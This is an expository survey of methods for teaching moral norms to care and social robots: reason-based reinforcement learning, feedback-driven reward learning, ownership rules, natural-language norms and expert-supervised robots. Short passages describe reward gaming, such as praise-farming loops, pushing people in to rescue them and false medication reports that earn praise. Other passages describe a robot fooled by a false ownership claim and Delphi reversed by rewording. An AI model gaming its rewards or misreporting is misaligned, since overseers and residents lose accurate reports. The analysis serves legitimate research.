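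Tracing is useful in practice mainly because it makes mistakes easier to correct. If staff disagree with a decision, they can find the three cases behind it and change a verdict or add a new case, without retraining the robot or rewriting its rules. Ramanayake and Nallur recommend updating the case base regularly because ethical views change. But editing a case also affects decisions in similar situations. Suppose a nurse changes a verdict to "alert" because one resident hides tablets under the pillow. If hiding tablets is not a stored feature, the robot will start reporting other residents who merely refuse the same medicine.

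## Correcting a robot by telling it the reason it missed

The nurse had a good reason for changing that verdict, but the case base could not record it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), from a group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken, describes an agent that learns from such reasons. After the agent makes a mistake, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and which fact made that right. Telling a care robot "You should have alerted someone, because this resident hides tablets" would ideally give it a new rule about hidden tablets without changing how it handles other refusals. So far, the design has been tested only in small grid worlds, with a computer program as the judge.

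### Rewards for the task, reasons for the ethics

The agent learns its ordinary task by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number as a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which specifies an action for each state, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ, the total is

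r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent learns to hurry.

Baum and colleagues use rewards to teach the agent its task and a separate set of rules to determine its moral obligations. The more obvious approach is to reward good conduct and penalise bad conduct. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, researchers modify the reward function more often than any other part of these systems. Baum and colleagues object that this approach requires someone to express moral quality as a number. They also doubt that an agent can justify an action by pointing out that it had the highest expected total reward.

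### Horty's logic of reasons

The rules follow a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule leads from a fact to an obligation, for example from "a person is drowning" to "rescue them". It holds unless something overrides it, much like a prima facie duty. Some rules can take priority over others. The rules and their priorities form the agent's reason theory.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery agent that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown if nobody pulls them out. The agent can also knock a person off the bridge by stepping onto their square. Its reason theory should eventually contain two rules:

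- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

The rules conflict when a person on the bridge is blocking the way to a person in the water. To find out what the agent ought to do, the program considers every set of rules that it might act on. Horty calls such a set a scenario. Within a scenario, a rule is

- triggered if the facts, together with the scenario's conclusions, imply the rule's condition;
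- conflicted if the facts, together with the scenario's conclusions, rule out what the rule requires;
- defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority requires something incompatible.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario S is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, or S = Binding(S). In the dilemma on the bridge, there are four scenarios to check:

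| Scenario | Binding rules without a priority | Binding rules if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Wait, rescue | Rescue |
| Wait | Wait (proper) | None |
| Rescue | Rescue (proper) | Rescue (proper) |
| Both rules | None | None |

Without a priority, there are two proper scenarios, and the agent picks one at random. If rescue has priority, only one is left.

The program then turns obligations into movements. For each obligation, it has a list of the actions that could be the first step towards fulfilling it. The agent may only take an action that is on the list for every obligation in the chosen scenario. This filter, which Baum and colleagues call a moral shield, is a kind of ethical governor. If the agent is standing in front of the bridge and has chosen to wait, the shield blocks the step down onto the bridge. It still allows the agent to move left, right or up, to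 stay put, or to pull someone out of the water. The agent then takes whichever permitted action its policy for delivering the package recommends.

The program also uses these lists to detect conflicts. The obligation to rescue the swimmer requires a step down and the obligation to wait forbids it, so no action is on both lists. If the swimmer were on the agent's own side of the river, the agent could fulfil both obligations and would not need a priority between them.

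### What a correction changes

Suppose the agent has both rules but no priority. It picks the waiting rule at random and stands still while the swimmer struggles. The judge replies with a pair, (rescue, drowning), meaning that the agent should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent then updates its reason theory in two steps:

1. If it has no rule from "drowning" to "rescue", it adds one.
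2. It ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it was acting on.

The rescue rule already exists, so only the ranking changes. From then on, the agent goes to the rescue whenever the two rules conflict.

Teaching this way takes little effort. The judge doesn't need to write a complete set of rules or score anything, and explaining what somebody did wrong comes naturally to people. But the judge only gives feedback after a mistake, so the agent can learn this priority only by getting the dilemma wrong. If it happens to pick the rescue rule, it stores no priority and picks at random again next time. Mistakes are harmless in a simulation, but a care home would want to rehearse its dilemmas with a robot before the robot faced them on the ward.

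### Where the update rule fails

Suppose one judge thinks rescue should come first and another thinks waiting should. After a correction from each, each rule ranks above the other. Horty's logic excludes circular priorities, but nothing in the published update rule prevents them. If we apply the definitions anyway, each rule defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty one, in which the agent has no obligations and the shield blocks nothing. The agent is then free to put delivering its package first, knocking one person off the bridge while the other drowns, even though both judges thought the package mattered least.

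Further corrections would not help, because the second step ranks the judge's rule above the rules the agent was acting on, and in this dilemma the agent is no longer acting on any. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work. For their first implementation, they planned to avoid it by using a program that gives only consistent feedback.

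Consistent feedback is not enough, because the second step also ranks the new rule above rules that did not conflict with it. For example, a single judge may firmly believe that the agent should never push anyone, even to save a life. The agent knows only the waiting rule. Someone is on the bridge, and someone else is drowning on the agent's side of the river, where a rescue would endanger nobody. The agent obeys the waiting rule but ignores the drowning person, so the judge tells it to rescue people who are drowning. The agent adds this rule and ranks it above waiting. When it later faces the real dilemma, it pushes the person off the bridge, which the judge never suggested. The judge objects and the agent adds the opposite priority, so each rule now ranks above the other.

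A care robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it keeps its camera off because a resident is undressed, and also fails to give a reminder. A nurse tells it that it should have reminded the resident because a tablet was due. The robot could have given the reminder with the camera off, but it learns from the correction to rank reminders above privacy. If it later needs the camera to check whether an undressed resident has swallowed a tablet, it will switch the camera on.

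An easy improvement would be to rank the new rule only above rules that conflict with it in that situation, since the program already identifies them. That would prevent the camera mistake and the circular priority created by the judge who opposes pushing. It would not resolve real disagreements between judges, which need a separate procedure, or fix facts that are too coarse. If the robot's only facts are "the patient refused" and "a dose was missed", even a consistent nurse who wants it to report a refused heart tablet but not a refused painkiller will teach it a circular priority.

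### The first implementation

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The main test used a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the lower shore, always falls into the water at the same spot and drowns after 15 steps. If the robot collides with the person on the bridge, that person always falls into the water.

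Dargasz changed the design by distinguishing moral goals from moral constraints. Rescuing someone is a goal, so a neural network trained for rescues takes control of the agent until it has pulled the person out. Not pushing anyone is a constraint, and it replaces the duty to wait. Another network estimates which action would push somebody, and the shield blocks any action that scores above 0.8. A third network delivers the package. The rescue and delivery networks each trained for 3,000 episodes, and the network that checks for pushing on the bridge trained on 30,000 randomised positions. After this training, the agent received feedback for 100 episodes.

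The judge was a program with its own reason theory, which contained both rules and gave priority to rescue. The agent learned exactly that theory. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. In the 44 episodes where its two obligations conflicted, it pushed 44 people off the bridge. The bridge-guarding network had correctly classified these steps as dangerous, but the agent took them because the judge had taught it to put rescue first.

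The test therefore shows that the mechanism can copy two rules and one priority that a programmer had already written down. It could not have exposed the update rule's fault of ranking rescue too high, because this judge already ranked rescue highest.

### Comparison with an agent trained on rewards

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives an agent separate rewards for its task and for ethical conduct. The comparison is valuable because, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, researchers generally compare their ethical designs with agents that have no ethics.

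The method comes from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. It combines the rewards into a single number,

task reward + w × (penalties for pushing + rewards for rescuing),

and looks for the smallest weight w at which the best policy is also the most ethical one. For an agent that always begins in the same place, a weight of 0.53 was enough. To cover every possible starting position, the weight had to be about 3.5, because an agent one step away from delivering its package needs a strong incentive to turn back for a swimmer.

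| In 1,000 test episodes | Agent with reasons | Agent with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent trained on rewards did better. It learned to wait a step for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. It also went to the dangerous spot in advance and waited for the person to fall in, so it made more rescues. The other agent often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell. Once someone was in the water, both agents were equally reliable at rescuing them.

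Dargasz argues that the agent trained on rewards had learned the wrong lesson, because it relied on the 15 steps and the fixed location, which are peculiar to this simulation. The judge was assumed not to know how long a swimmer could last, so it was reasonable to hurry. This is a fair criticism of the waiting at the dangerous spot, but a less convincing defence of pushing 44 people off a bridge when a short wait would have saved everyone.

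Dargasz also started every episode in the dilemma and made the outcomes random. A collision now had a 50% chance of knocking the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues in 1,000 episodes | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The agent hurried in every case, because its priorities take no account of probability. If the bridge would clear in one step, waiting exposes the swimmer to an additional 10% or 30% risk of drowning, while going immediately carries a 50% risk of putting a second person in the water. Many people would wait at 10% and some would at 30%, but this agent cannot distinguish between the two risks. Dargasz sees this as an advantage, because an agent trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour between 10% and 11%, at a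 threshold nobody chose. But Dargasz also calls the neglect of expected outcomes a notable limitation. The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does not work when outcomes are random, so it could not be compared on this test.

### Knowing the reason without having the skill

Other tests changed the surroundings after training. In one, Dargasz had people fall into the water from a bridge instead of from the shore. In another, a person who had been permanently blocking one of two bridges moved to the other.

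| Before any retraining | Agent with reasons | Agent with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot moved: rescues | 99, with someone in the water in 396 episodes | 61, with someone in the water in 791 episodes |
| Blocked bridge changed: packages delivered | 1,000 of 1,000 | 477 of 1,000 |
| Blocked bridge changed: people pushed | 438 | 195 |

Both agents did badly in the new surroundings. The agent with reasons still inferred that it ought to rescue the swimmer, but its skills did not transfer. It went to the old spot, and at the newly blocked bridge it pushed people without detecting any conflict, because the network for that bridge had not been trained on cases with a person standing there.

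The design makes repairs easier. After the dangerous spot moved, Dargasz only had to retrain the rescue network, for 7,000 episodes. The agent trained on rewards needed a new weight and 30,000 episodes of training from scratch. Adapting to the blocked bridge took more work. With only the guarding network retrained, the agent stopped pushing people but delivered just 586 packages, because it kept trying a route the shield had closed. It recovered once the delivery network was also retrained. On a larger grid, of nine by nine squares with three bridges and four people, the agent with reasons again delivered every package, while the search for an ethical weight exceeded its two-hour limit.

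The judge's feedback could not improve these skills. The judge expected the agent to rescue whoever fell in first and to stay off an occupied bridge. The agent had learned from its rewards to rescue the nearest person first and to walk onto an occupied bridge as long as it didn't bump into anyone. It ignored the judge's repeated objections because it already had the right reason. A nurse might have similar trouble correcting a robot that has learned it should comfort a crying resident but does it badly.

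Rewards can also still cause ethical mistakes. Dargasz rewarded the agent only when the last person was out of the water, because a reward for each rescue might have taught it to push people in to rescue them. As printed, the formula also gives the reward if the last person in the water drowns, since the simulation removes drowned people from the map. The falling number of rescues in the random tests suggests that the program does not have this flaw. The printed formula still shows how easily a flawed reward could undermine a sound set of reasons.

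### Priorities that depend on the case

Baum and colleagues took the idea for their update rule from a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty on acquiring norms piecemeal. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Canavotto described continuing this work with Horty and Eric Pacuit. They model the process on common law, where many judges build up a body of norms by deciding particular cases, and discuss a robot childminder as a possible application. Courts bound by precedent are supposed to decide consistently with earlier cases or explain why the new one is different, a safeguard that the bridge agent lacks. A childminder robot could likewise refuse to store a correction that creates a circle, and ask the parent how the new situation differs from the earlier ones.

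Fixed priorities are also a limitation when the right choice depends on a matter of degree, such as the chance of rescue. Dargasz suggests using another version of Horty's logic, in which a rule can have a priority as its conclusion. The bridge agent might then have one rule that gives priority to not pushing if a safe action leaves a good enough chance of rescue, and another that gives priority to rescue if none does. Someone would have to decide what chance is good enough, but the threshold would at least be visible among the agent's reasons. Dargasz thinks the moral judge should set it, not the programmer.

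Another difficulty is that a strict order never lets several weaker reasons add up. If a resident's refusal ranks above each of three mild concerns about health, it also outweighs all three together. *Decision makers without reasons*, a thesis from Utrecht University, assigns numbers to Horty's rules so that reasons can add up, and sketches how a program could learn these numbers. This raises again the question of who chooses the numbers, which the Saarbrücken group had hoped to avoid.

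Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues have since extended their design in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which divides an agent into three modules, one of them responsible for moral reasoning. They report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They also say the same structure could handle laws, cultural conventions and an organisation's policies, which would suit a care robot that has to follow house rules as well as moral norms. The extended design has not yet been thoroughly evaluated.

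### What a care robot would need

The bridge agent has only two duties to learn, and Dargasz knew both in advance. The networks for fulfilling them were ready before the first correction. If a judge taught the agent an unforeseen duty, it would have a reason to act but no trained way of doing so. Dargasz proposes that a future system recognise what kind of duty it has learned, create a suitable network and train it while the agent keeps working. In a care home, that training would have to happen away from the residents.

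The agent also puts moral obligations ahead of its task, however small the moral gain. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could have taken a slightly longer route and delivered its package on the way, but it went straight to the person. A care robot with the same design would stop serving lunch for any moral reason on its list, even if it had nearly finished and the other matter could wait.

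A care robot would need human judges too. Dargasz intends a person or a group to do the judging and suggests including ethicists, but nobody has yet tested whether care workers' reasons would fit into rules of this kind. A nurse might say "because she wasn't herself today", which is a good reason on the ward but very hard to turn into a condition that a program can check.

The agent also receives error-free data from the simulation on whether someone is on the bridge or in the water. The judge can cite only facts like these, which the designers have already named and the agent receives along with the state. A care robot would have to recognise pain, confusion or reluctance from speech and camera images. If it has no way to detect hidden tablets, it cannot turn the nurse's explanation about the resident who hides them into a rule.

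## Teaching norms through instruction, reward and live supervision

The bridge agent's judge gives feedback only after the agent makes a mistake. People who train an apprentice also say what to do next, praise or criticise as the apprentice works, and step in before anything goes wrong. Several groups have built programs that learn in these ways. The programs that learn norms have mostly run in simulations, while experts working with real robots and real users have mainly taught the robots to tutor and coach well.

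### Surveying a community before teaching its norms

Malle's group at Brown University starts by finding out which norms a community already has. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose four stages:

1. Survey the community and compile a list of norms for each context in which the robot will work.
2. Build a program that uses the list to plan its actions.
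3. Have members of the community judge these plans in a game, and correct the list.
4. Repeat this in more realistic simulations, and put the robot to work once people find it reliable.

By their definition, a norm exists only if enough people in the community follow it and also demand that others do. This demand separates a norm, such as queueing, from a common habit, such as putting milk in coffee. Each norm has a force between −1 (strictly forbidden) and 1 (strictly required).

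In a pilot survey, 80 Mechanical Turk workers looked at pictures of places such as a library or a beach and typed what one should do there, or what one is not allowed to do. Of the 80 most common prescriptions (ten for each of eight places), 70 belonged to only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. In another survey, 100 people judged whether a given norm applied to a place. More than 90% recognised the place's own prescriptions, and about half accepted prescriptions from other places. For prohibitions, the figures were roughly 80% and 70%. People may be vaguer about prohibitions, but some prohibitions do apply in many places.

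A robot can't easily learn prohibitions by watching people, because those who obey them provide few examples of a violation. In the game, the robot can safely propose something forbidden and let a person object. The person can tell the robot that it has mistaken the context, that it lacks a norm, or that one norm matters more than another.

The robot then picks the plan with the smallest penalty for violating norms. Efficiency counts as a norm too, perhaps with a force of 0.3. If announcing oneself before entering a patient's room has a force of 0.6, a short delay carries a smaller penalty than entering unannounced, so the robot stops to announce itself. It gets no reward for obeying norms, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards just for not crashing into objects.

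As of 2020, Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full method. Their pilots surveyed online workers about public places, but the norms for a hospital robot would have to come from that hospital's staff and patients. Whether a community's norms deserve to be followed is a separate question.

### Treating norms as an unknown reward

The group then applied part of this plan to reinforcement learning. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) assume that the teacher has in mind a reward function that the robot doesn't know. The robot looks for the reward function that best explains what the teacher says.

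The estimated reward for a state s is R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) lists the state's features and w is a set of weights. Using its current weights, the program calculates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. It turns these values into probabilities of acting:

π(a | s; w) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b.

The teacher can change the weights in two ways:

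- **Instruction.** The teacher names the right action, a*. The program adjusts w to raise the product of π(a* | s; w) over all the instructions so far, which is the likelihood of doing everything it has been told to do.
- **Evaluation.** The teacher gives the robot's last action a score, f. The program adjusts w to lower −f × log π(a | s; w), so praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely.

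Under these formulas, criticism is a slow way to break a habit. Suppose the robot has two routes and takes the forbidden one 99% of the time, and the program adjusts its weights by simple gradient steps. If the teacher names the other route, the correction is proportional to 0.99. If the teacher gives the forbidden route a score of −2, the correction is proportional to only 2 × 0.01, or 0.02. The instruction therefore changes the weights about 50 times as much as the criticism.

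The test used a 5-by-10 grid of squares in five colours. The robot had to reach a square of the goal colour and avoid prohibited colours, which stood for rooms it should not enter. The teachers were also programs. Robots trained with a mix of instruction and evaluation usually reached the goal and rarely broke a norm. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation.

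One kind of evaluating teacher did badly because it scored the long-term prospects of the robot's whole strategy, while the robot treated each score as feedback on its latest action. Far-sighted robots then reached the goal but broke many norms, and short-sighted robots obeyed the norms but rarely reached the goal. A human teacher could cause the same misunderstanding by frowning at where the robot seems to be heading rather than at what it just did.

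In a fuller paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), people teaching a simulated robot used both instructive and evaluative feedback without prompting. They chose between the two according to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. In the grid world, the robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on movements within each room.

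This robot learns where it may go, which is only a small part of behaving well. Because its reward depends on the square it enters, the robot cannot learn to knock first unless somebody adds "has knocked" to the description of the state. Malle and colleagues had already raised the deeper problem that an ordinary reward function doesn't distinguish a community's norm from one person's preference. For example, a teacher who dislikes blue would give the same scores as one who knows that the blue rooms are private.

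Other designs keep the norms explicit. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) write the norms by hand, such as a rule that a buyer must pay before leaving with the goods, and a program derives the rewards from them. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little infer from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. Their agent must take the obligatory actions, so it has much less to learn by trial and error.

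### Learning not to touch other people's things

A robot can also learn explicit rules from a few objections. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) demonstrates this with Baxter, a two-armed robot clearing a table. When Baxter is about to throw away a red object, a user says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The program learns that the object has an owner, that it must not throw it away, and that a general rule protects the user's belongings. It also uses position, colour and recent handling to guess what else the user owns.

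The learning algorithm resembles GenEth's, but it tolerates a few exceptions and updates its rules after every example. The robot represents ownership as a probability. If it estimates a 75% chance that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule against throwing away owned things applies with a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys the rule if that strength exceeds a threshold the user sets.

An objection may have more than one explanation. If someone stops the robot from throwing away an apparently ownerless cup, either the cup has an owner or the robot is missing a rule. The program looks for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with its existing ones. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its belief about the owner by Bayes' theorem:

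P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a cup has one possible owner, with a probability of 20%, and the robot's only rule forbids throwing away owned things. If a person objects to the robot throwing the cup away, the probability that the cup is owned becomes 1 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so a single objection makes the robot certain. But the person may have objected because the cup was full of tea.

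Tan and colleagues tested the program on 20 simulated blocks. Five had no owner, and three people owned five each. The program had to learn three rules: never throw away a block that has an owner, never pick up the second person's blocks, and never collect red blocks.

| Share of blocks with known permissions | Accuracy, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
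| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. In a further test, the program learned while carrying out a task. It averaged 6.3 mistakes when told to throw everything away, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing, and 6.3 when told to collect everything, compared with 8.75. The results are good for so few examples, but with little information the program often learned rules that meant something different from the real ones.

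The demonstration also exposed a weakness. Baxter refused when a second user told it to throw away the first user's object, but obeyed after the second user claimed to be the object's sole owner. In a care home, a confused resident could have a neighbour's photographs thrown away by saying they were his own.

### Learning norms from sentences

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that learns norms from plain English sentences. It turns each sentence into a record of a behaviour, its context, how permissible the behaviour is, and how common it is. Because the program stores permissibility and frequency separately, it can learn both "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" without marking stealing as permissible.

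The program combines conflicting sentences using Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows part of a belief to remain uncommitted. For each sentence, it assigns 0.9 to the sentence's meaning and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It then multiplies the assignments from different sentences, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

In one example, five sources comment on eating on the bus:

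| Source | Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | You may | Optional |
| Close friend | You should not | Forbidden |
| Another friend | Do not | Forbidden |
| Stranger | You should | Obligatory |
| Sign | You can | Optional |

The program assigns about 48% to optional, 48% to forbidden and 4% to obligatory. This is a reasonable summary of the conflict, but the program reaches it by discarding 99.8% of the combined evidence as contradictory. It also gives the driver and the stranger equal weight, although the driver is in a better position to know.

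The method turns small majorities into high confidence. If two people say something is optional and one says it is forbidden, the formula gives "optional" 0.908, just above the program's 0.9 threshold for accepting a norm. With three against one, the figure rises to 0.99. Two care workers could therefore outvote a third who knew about a resident's allergy.

Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Olson and Forbus wrote or simplified many of the sentences and asked only about norms in the training set, so the test shows that the program stores and combines such sentences correctly, but not that it could follow a nurse's ordinary speech. The contexts in which the norms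 apply are also mainly places. Olson and Forbus remark that an elder-care system should avoid asking about a husband who has just died, but this norm depends on an event in someone's life.

### A tutor supervised in school

Domain experts often can't put their skill into words. *LEADOR* (Winkle and Senft, 2021) reports that therapists adjust to each client so intuitively that an earlier study could not extract clear rules from them. The paper recommends having the expert control the robot among its real users while it learns, until the expert trusts it to work alone.

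Their method draws on two field studies. For the first, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, took a Nao robot to two primary schools in Plymouth. Children aged eight to ten played a touchscreen game about which animals eat what, and the robot gave hints and encouragement. The person who taught the robot was a psychology PhD student, not a schoolteacher. The training went as follows:

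1. The teacher picked one of 655 actions on a tablet and marked the features of the game that made it relevant.
2. The program stored the action and these features with a reward of 1.
3. In later situations, it found the most similar stored example of each action and multiplied the similarity by the reward. It suggested the action with the highest result, if that was above a threshold.
4. The teacher accepted the suggestion (reward 1) or refused it (reward −1). If the teacher did nothing, the robot went ahead after a short delay.

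The teacher supervised sessions with 25 children, which lasted a little over three hours in total. The robot then worked alone with 25 others, and a third group of 25 had a robot that gave no help during the game. For the five main types of action, the published statistics imply about 49 actions per child under supervision and 56 when the robot was alone.

The autonomous robot had learned the teacher's timing for each type of action, although it used some types more or less often than she did. Children with either active robot discovered more correct pairs of animals and food than those with the passive robot. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that game results improved by 10 to 30%. But the children did not learn more. On a scale where 1 means learning everything they had not known before, the average gain was 0.11 with the supervised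 robot, 0.14 with the autonomous one and 0.12 with the passive one. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-written or even random policy might have worked as well, since they compared the taught robot only with no help at all.

The team had expected the teacher to intervene less as the robot improved, but the rates at which she accepted and refused suggestions stayed roughly constant. According to a published log, the robot made eight suggestions in the first minute of a game with the 23rd child. The teacher accepted two, replaced two with something else and answered four with "wait". Training ended two children later, and a program that accepted every suggestion replaced the teacher. The robot was then fully autonomous in that nobody intervened, but its teacher would still not have accepted most of its suggestions.

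### A running coach in the gym

In the second study, a fitness instructor taught a Pepper robot to coach beginners through Couch to 5k, the British health service's nine-week running programme. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues first spent 12.5 hours with the instructor, designing the robot's actions and choosing what information it would need, such as heart rate, speed and personality (*In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, 2020). Ten people then took part in a university gym, and one dropped out midway. The instructor's own actions got a reward of 1, as did the robot's suggestions that he accepted. Suggestions he ignored got 0, and those he refused got −1.

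After 151 training sessions (a total given in Winkle's doctoral thesis), the robot ran 28 sessions with nine people without human intervention. It had learned which actions to use with which runners. Its mix of actions differed significantly between two runners who the instructor thought needed different support, whereas a set of rules written with the same instructor produced almost identical behaviour for both. The runners' comments were also encouraging, but Winkle and colleagues call these results preliminary.

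According to the paper, the robot did not learn when to speak and made a suggestion at every opportunity, so the team had to limit it to one every 30 seconds. Winkle and colleagues suspect that this happened because the learning algorithm was simple and there was no way to record that doing nothing was right. When the instructor refused a joke, the program learned not to joke in that situation, but it could still suggest something else. UWE Bristol's *World's first robotic personal trainer guides gym-goers through exercise programme* nevertheless reports that the robot learned when to offer praise.

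### Good coaching and right conduct

Most of what these two experts taught was practical, such as when a hint helps a child or which runner responds to a challenge, but some of it had a moral side. The instructor left "speed up" out of the written rules because using it at the wrong time could be unsafe, and he left out jokes because a badly timed one could spoil the session. During live training he could judge both as they came up. But the program stored the same −1 for a dangerous instruction as for a feeble joke, so it learned to avoid both but not that the dangerous instruction was worse.

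Neither expert had to weigh a person's wishes against their health, or decide whether to report someone. The designers had also set many of the limits in advance by choosing the list of actions. For example, a robot coach with no action for insulting a runner doesn't need to learn that insults are wrong. The coach could express sympathy to keep someone running, and the instructor's buttons recorded whether this suited the moment, but not whether a machine should do it at all. Winkle's thesis considers the ethics of persuasive robots separately, with reference to a published standard for ethical robot design.

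Three later papers, all from 2025, also concentrate on skill. *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a robot that draws on a senior facilitator's judgement to advise novices during online group sessions. The robot explains its advice and leaves the intervention to the novice, which is a cautious use of expert knowledge. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, children teach a robot by telling it whether its answers are right or wrong. According to *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, live teaching by experts takes a lot of resources.

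A nurse could supervise a medication robot in the same way and veto a bad suggestion before it affected anyone. Getting enough examples would be difficult, though. A robot running coach can practise encouragement dozens of times in a session, but a ward may go for weeks without a resident refusing a vital medicine.

### How scores can mislead a robot

A score, like a bare yes or no, doesn't include the teacher's reason. In the log of the 23rd child, the robot suggested congratulating the child, the teacher answered "wait", and 1.5 seconds later she chose congratulations herself. If the program counted "wait" as a refusal, it stored −1 and then 1 for the same action. The teacher may have wanted a short pause or needed time to think. Similarly, if a nurse refuses a robot's suggestion to report a missed painkiller, the robot can't tell whether painkillers are unimportant, this resident values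 privacy or the doctor already knows. Marking the relevant features, as Senft's teacher did, narrows the possible reasons.

Teachers are also inconsistent. According to her diary, Senft's teacher cancelled suggestions wholesale in the first three sessions to avoid inappropriate ones. Later she let many through, but still tended to block suggestions "even when they are valid". The program had no way to discount these refusals. Feedback from several teachers would probably vary even more. Combining kinds of feedback may help, because one kind can supply what another lacks, but Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, warn that each kind may bring its own biases.

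A robot that tries to maximise praise may learn to please its teacher instead of doing what the teacher wants. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that people use praise to convey what they mean. Suppose a carer says "good" for each of three steps towards a resident's door, and the robot counts each "good" as a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If stepping back carries no penalty, a robot that steps forward and back forever earns 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The Brown program avoids this problem because it uses scores as evidence about the goal instead of adding them to its reward.

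Praise also stops when the teacher leaves. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) finds in simulations that agents can then unlearn what they were taught, unless they have learned an internal model that predicts the missing rewards. Such a model would keep a care robot's habits stable at night, when few staff are around, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the praise. For instance, a nurse who can't watch every visit may score the robot on its reports. A false report that a resident has taken a tablet would then earn the same praise as a true one, and the robot could go on making false reports after the nurse goes home.

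## Language models as the source of a social robot's moral judgements

The programs described so far begin with few or no norms, so people must supply them. A language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text, will answer a question about a patient who refuses a tablet before anyone has taught it about care. Its answer reflects the text it learned from and the further training its maker gave it. Experts who work on a robot that uses such a model therefore correct or constrain moral judgements it already makes.

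### What the robot arrives with

Developers of earlier social robots wrote rules or collected data from small groups, so they knew roughly whom a robot had learned from. In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue that training on internet-scale data takes away much of developers' control over whom a robot learns from. In their example, a robot misreads a neurodivergent person's behaviour as discomfort, backs away, and explains that it is giving the person space, which makes the mistake look considerate.

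Models made for robots are also built on general-purpose models. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and talks to people, on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Whatever Gemini 3.5 Flash learned about privacy or consent probably carries over to the robot, unless later training changes it.

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to train a language model specifically for moral judgement. It learned from verdicts supplied by crowd workers, not ethicists. People who tried the online version soon found that they could reverse some verdicts by rewording the question. General-purpose models then began to give moral opinions without such training. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues,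 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's above those written by people.

### Where experts can intervene

Experts can influence a model-driven robot at four points:

- **Written principles.** They write or edit rules that the model reads before each decision.
- **Example verdicts.** They judge sample situations, and developers train the model on these judgements or include a few in its instructions.
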